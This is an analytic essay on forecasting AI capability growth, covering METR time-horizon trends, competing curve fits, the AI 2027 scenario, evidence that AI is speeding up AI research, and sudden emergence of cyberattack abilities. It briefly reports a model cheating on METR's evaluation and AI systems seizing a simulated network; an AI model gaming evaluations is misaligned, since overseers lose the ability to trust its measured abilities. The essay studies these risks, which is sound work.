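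By November that support was weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's systems had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

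The judgement about July may still be right. But a reason to expect later systems to be safe must also hold for more capable systems, just as the conservation of energy also holds in a warmer climate.

Limits on access come closest. A system with no network connection can't send files over the internet, regardless of its goals or abilities. It might still persuade a person to carry the files out, and somebody has to check that the limit is real. In the four hacking incidents, people believed the systems were offline when they were not. Most commercial uses also require giving the system some access.

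Another possible reason to trust a clean test result would be a method of detecting misalignment that keeps working as systems improve. Researchers can deliberately train a system to have a hidden fault, then ask a separate team to find it. If the team finds 95% of such faults in one generation of systems, 94% in the next and 95% in the one after, there is some reason to trust a clean result in the fourth. If the figures are 95%, 85% and 60%, a clean result deserves less trust each time, even though every released system has passed. Researchers could make the test harder by predicting the fourth figure before measuring it, much as a river model can be tuned on wet years and tested on dry ones. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so the detection rates would probably be too optimistic.

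## Extending AI capability trends to later systems

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's systems to be low in July 2026, mainly because the systems lacked many abilities. How long that lasts depends on how fast AI improves. To predict this, people usually draw a curve through the measured abilities of past systems and extend it. A curve that fits past systems closely may still predict the next one badly, because the methods, chips and researchers behind it may differ from those behind the last.

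### An S-curve that fitted better

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time) had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that an S-curve was a serious alternative. An S-curve starts out almost exponential, grows fastest at a midpoint called the inflection point, and then levels off. They took METR's figures for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

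Horizon = ceiling × 1 / (1 + e^−(a × date + b))

by adjusting the ceiling, a and b. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The inflection point came out as 6 June 2025, so the fastest growth was apparently already over.

The typical error in the horizons was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential. The S-curve's advantage is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same 15 systems they used to fit the curve. An exponential is also an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve could not have done worse than the exponential.

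The choice of scale made the difference look larger. If a curve is off by 50% for a system with a horizon of 4 minutes, the squared error is 4. If it is off by 10% for a system with a horizon of 160 minutes, the squared error is 256. The newest few systems therefore largely determined the score. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, and on that scale the exponential accounted for 98% of the variation. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They said they were only showing how fragile the existing forecasts were, not offering a rigorous one, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

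Their S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured in December but which was not among the 15 systems, already had a horizon of about five hours. Later in February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimate of about 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in May, with a horizon of 16 hours or more and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The lower ends of both intervals are above the S-curve's ceiling. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

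The same paper also had a more elaborate model that treated a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for its basic training and one for training in reasoning. That model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The simple S-curve, which failed within weeks, had fitted much more closely. Its average squared error was 27 and the elaborate model's was 204, though Ge and colleagues warned against comparing the two directly.

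### Why the early part of a curve does not reveal its ceiling

METR gives two reasons for not using an S-curve. It has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that start out the same:

| Exponential (hours) | S-curve with a 200-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 20-hour ceiling |
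|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 32 | 28 | 12 |
| 128 | 78 | 17 |

When the horizon is around 2 hours, the two S-curves differ by less than 10%. The uncertainty in METR's measurements is far larger, so nobody could have told the ceilings apart.

Growth must slow eventually, but it may not slow soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects other cases in which forecasters expected a trend to bend sooner than it did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, as energy forecasters did for the growth of solar power.

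The essay recommends understanding the process behind a trend if possible. Otherwise it suggests assuming that the trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another t years is then

t / (T + t)

AI had been improving rapidly for about seven years, so the rule gives a 22% chance that the trend would change within another two. The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began with the first reasoning systems, in September 2024, it was about two years old, and the chance rises to about 50%. Either starting date is defensible, so the rule is useful mainly as a warning against confidently predicting an immediate slowdown.

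### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers in 2027. One of the models used to estimate its dates extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In that model, the group gave considerable weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

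Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at one second or one hour. If each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, this takes 90 months. The first three doublings take 12.2 months in the first case and 12.8 in the second, a difference of less than three weeks, so a year of data could hardly distinguish the two forecasts even though their horizons become infinite almost four years apart.

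The blogger titotal criticised the model that June in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that METR's data gave little support to the accelerating curve. Several quite different explanations, each with its own curve, could fit the same points. For instance, a few recent systems above the old trend might be the start of a runaway acceleration, a lasting move to a faster pace or a burst that was nearly over.

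Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but defended the accelerating curve. The case for it had always included arguments besides its fit to the data. An AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. It may also take fewer new skills to get from one-year to two-year tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland added that people have to plan around some assumption about timing, and that a rough model is better than none.

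This is the right kind of reply, since it relies on something other than the fit. But it shows only that growth might have to accelerate eventually, not that the acceleration had started by 2025 or that 10% was a better guess than 5%.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. A few months later, it graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. But METR reported in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up research a great deal, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the original scenario. So by the end of the year, a forecast that had seemed too fast was looking too slow about research speedup, an important part of it. In *Quickly,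 There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the group has moved its dates closer again.

### How much the doubling time matters

Forecasters who simply extended the old exponential were also wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026 when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at 5 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Cotra's forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". At one doubling every seven months, the horizon should have taken nearly nine months to grow from 5 hours to the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, but the two systems came out less than three months apart.

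The Opus 4.6 measurement is weak evidence on its own, because it is noisy and its interval includes 5 hours. But other forecasts failed in the same direction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* studies the tasks that AI systems can do without writing out their reasoning. The team had extrapolated a horizon of 30 minutes for such tasks by the end of the decade, and GPT-6 Astra was years ahead of that trend. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the team's 37 benchmarks, so measuring it properly now requires longer tasks.

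Forecasters get different growth rates by choosing different periods. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, estimated the first three doubling times in the table. The last one corresponds to the tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026.

| Period used | Doubling time (days) | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
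| Long-run trend | 210 | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 2024 | 185 | 3.9-fold | 15-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 | 6.5-fold | 42-fold |
| Early 2026 estimate | 110 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

At the slowest rate, a 5-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 55 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. At the fastest rate, it would grow to about 500 hours, or three months. Both rates come from fitting an exponential to METR's data, but an employer might prepare very differently for the two outcomes.

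Errors in METR's measurements of human working time probably do not explain the differences. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error could make all the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check could not account for the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with the rest and could change the doubling time.

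Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement in ability would look like acceleration across the 2-to-30-minute range. But this can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the leading systems already had time horizons above 30 minutes by then.

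### Testing curves on systems that came later

A fairer way to choose between curves is to hide the later systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight types of curve and four measures of ability. The measures were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch's own index of general capability, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. The eight types were:

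- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest
- a line that could bend once
- five curves that steepen over time, some of them slightly and one so sharply that it reaches infinity on a fixed date

Epoch fitted each type of curve to the systems released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later ones, and recorded the errors. It then added the next system to the data and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the following six months. This test protects against overfitting because a flexible curve is not rated better for passing close to the points it was fitted to.

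The two separate lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the others, did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI puts the rates on its own index at 14 points a year for reasoning systems and 6 for the others. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, which a program can check and developers can easily use for training. Progress in other areas may not have accelerated. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems appeared, so it could have missed a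 change there.

This is much better evidence than Ge and colleagues' comparison. But none of Epoch's curves was an S-curve, so it doesn't show how well an S-curve would have predicted the later systems.

The method also has a more basic limit: it cannot predict a change in trend that the earlier scores show no sign of. Suppose an index stands at 100, 103, 106 and 109 in successive half-years, and then a new training method raises it to 116 and 123. A straight line fitted to the first four scores predicts 112 and 115. A curve that is free to steepen does no better, because those four scores lie exactly on a line. It becomes clear that two lines fit best only after the later scores are in.

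Similarly, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning systems in June 2024, because no company had released one. Epoch's analysts knew in 2026 that such systems had arrived, so they included two separate lines among their candidates. Their test can show that a change has happened and how well each curve performs afterwards, but it can't predict the next change.

### When the source of progress changes

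Reasoning systems came from several changes made within a few months of each other. Developers used much more reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let systems write out long chains of reasoning and use more computing power on each answer. Epoch could not separate the effects of these changes.

It matters which change was responsible, because some kinds of progress run out sooner than others. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving chips from other training. At 50%, it can only double the amount this way, and further growth requires buying more chips. On this basis, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This argument from a mechanism was reasonable, and better than assuming that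 a tenfold yearly increase would continue, but it did not address other sources of progress that might take over.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its systems at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR's staff. They spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, staffing and the test scores of unreleased systems. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their rough estimate that about 80% of it came from using AI in the research itself.

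The unreleased systems helped considerably in distinguishing a one-off jump from faster progress. As thezvi points out, with public systems alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Suppose an index normally gains 10 points a year. After six months, it would be up 10 points with either a one-off jump of 5 points or a doubled rate. After a full year, it would be up 15 points with the jump and 20 with the doubled rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased systems between July and October, and their scores fit the faster rate better.

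Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' systems are included. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and Naam found far slower growth in OpenAI's figures for real research tasks. AI is probably speeding up this research, but the factor of two is much less certain.

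The finding surprised people who study the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Almost no research up to 2024 was done with much help from AI, so data from those years could not be used to estimate its effect.

### From faster progress to runaway progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. AI capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods, which get more from each unit of computing. If each supplied half of the old growth, and growth doubles while training runs expand at the old rate, the contribution from better methods must triple, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

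Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a common economic formula,

Rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing for experiments)

To triple the rate with the same amount of computing, researchers must get nine times as much done. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers may now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

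Employees using the best internal system gave a similar answer of about twelvefold in informal polls, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. The formula isn't strong evidence either, because its result depends on giving work and computing equal weight. Under that assumption, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of discovery by 41%. If work mattered more than computing, the required speed-up would be smaller.

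Cotra's larger worry is that the process could feed on itself, since faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. A naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) within a year. The table shows three ways in which progress could continue, measured in years of progress at the old pace:

| Year to October | Back to the old pace | Steady at double | Doubling every year |
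|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2028 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 14 |

All three match the only year for which METR has measured an overall acceleration. Choosing between them depends on whether better AI will speed up research faster than new ideas become harder to find, and whether chips or data will run short. METR saw no important bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

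### Predicting from the scale of training

AI developers also extend curves that have the size of a training run, rather than the date, along the bottom. During its basic training, a language system learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. A typical formula is

Loss = E + A / Cᵇ

where C is the amount of computing, E is the lowest loss attainable, and A and b come from fitting the results of small training runs. If E is 1.7, A is 1 and b is 0.1, the loss falls from 2.70 to 2.49 with ten times as much computing, to 2.33 with a hundred times and to 2.20 with a thousand. Such curves, known as scaling laws, can be extended a long way. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

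People care more about what a system can do than about its loss, but loss is a poor guide to what it can do. If one word in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a long multiplication, a system could go from getting all of these answers wrong to getting them all right with almost no change in its average loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published attempts to predict scores on particular tasks and found that the scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes, such as testing on slightly different data, could alter the trend completely.

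Reinforcement learning also has scaling curves. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare training methods. They used an S-curve to describe how a system's score on held-out problems rises with training computation, and successfully predicted the later progress of a run that took 100,000 processor-hours.

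An S-curve failed for the time horizon but worked here because Khatri and colleagues increased only the amount of computing and kept the system, the training method and the type of problem the same. A curve of time horizons against release dates combines the effects of everything that companies changed between systems. Khatri and colleagues also found that different training methods had different ceilings, so a developer can use a curve like theirs to decide whether to continue a run, but not to find the ceiling of an untried method. Scaling laws for loss, however accurate, did not predict in 2023 what reasoning training would add a year later.

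### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some dangerous abilities hardly show up in a trend until a system has them. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can break into simulated company networks. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against the hardest of these. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reported that two systems from the next generation had taken over that network without help in every run they completed. A real company might be harder to attack, because the simulated networks had no people defending them, the AI systems' safeguards were switched off, and a setup mistake gave the AI systems more access than intended.

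If three successive systems all score zero, a line through their scores is flat and predicts another zero. The true chances of success might have been one in a billion, one in a million and one in a thousand, but a handful of attempts would give the same score in each case. Zero successes in ten attempts is reasonably consistent even with a success rate of 25%.

An attack on a network consists of many steps, and failure at any of them can stop it. Steady improvement at the separate steps can therefore look like a sudden leap in the final result, as it can for an office task with many requirements. If an attack has 30 steps, raising the chance of success at each from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing them all from about 0.1% to 21%.

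Evaluators can get some warning by recording how far each attempt goes. If three successive systems typically complete 6, 13 and 21 steps of a 30-step task, the trend is clear even though all three score zero. The date of the first success would still be uncertain, because the last nine steps might be the hardest, or one new skill might be enough to complete them all.
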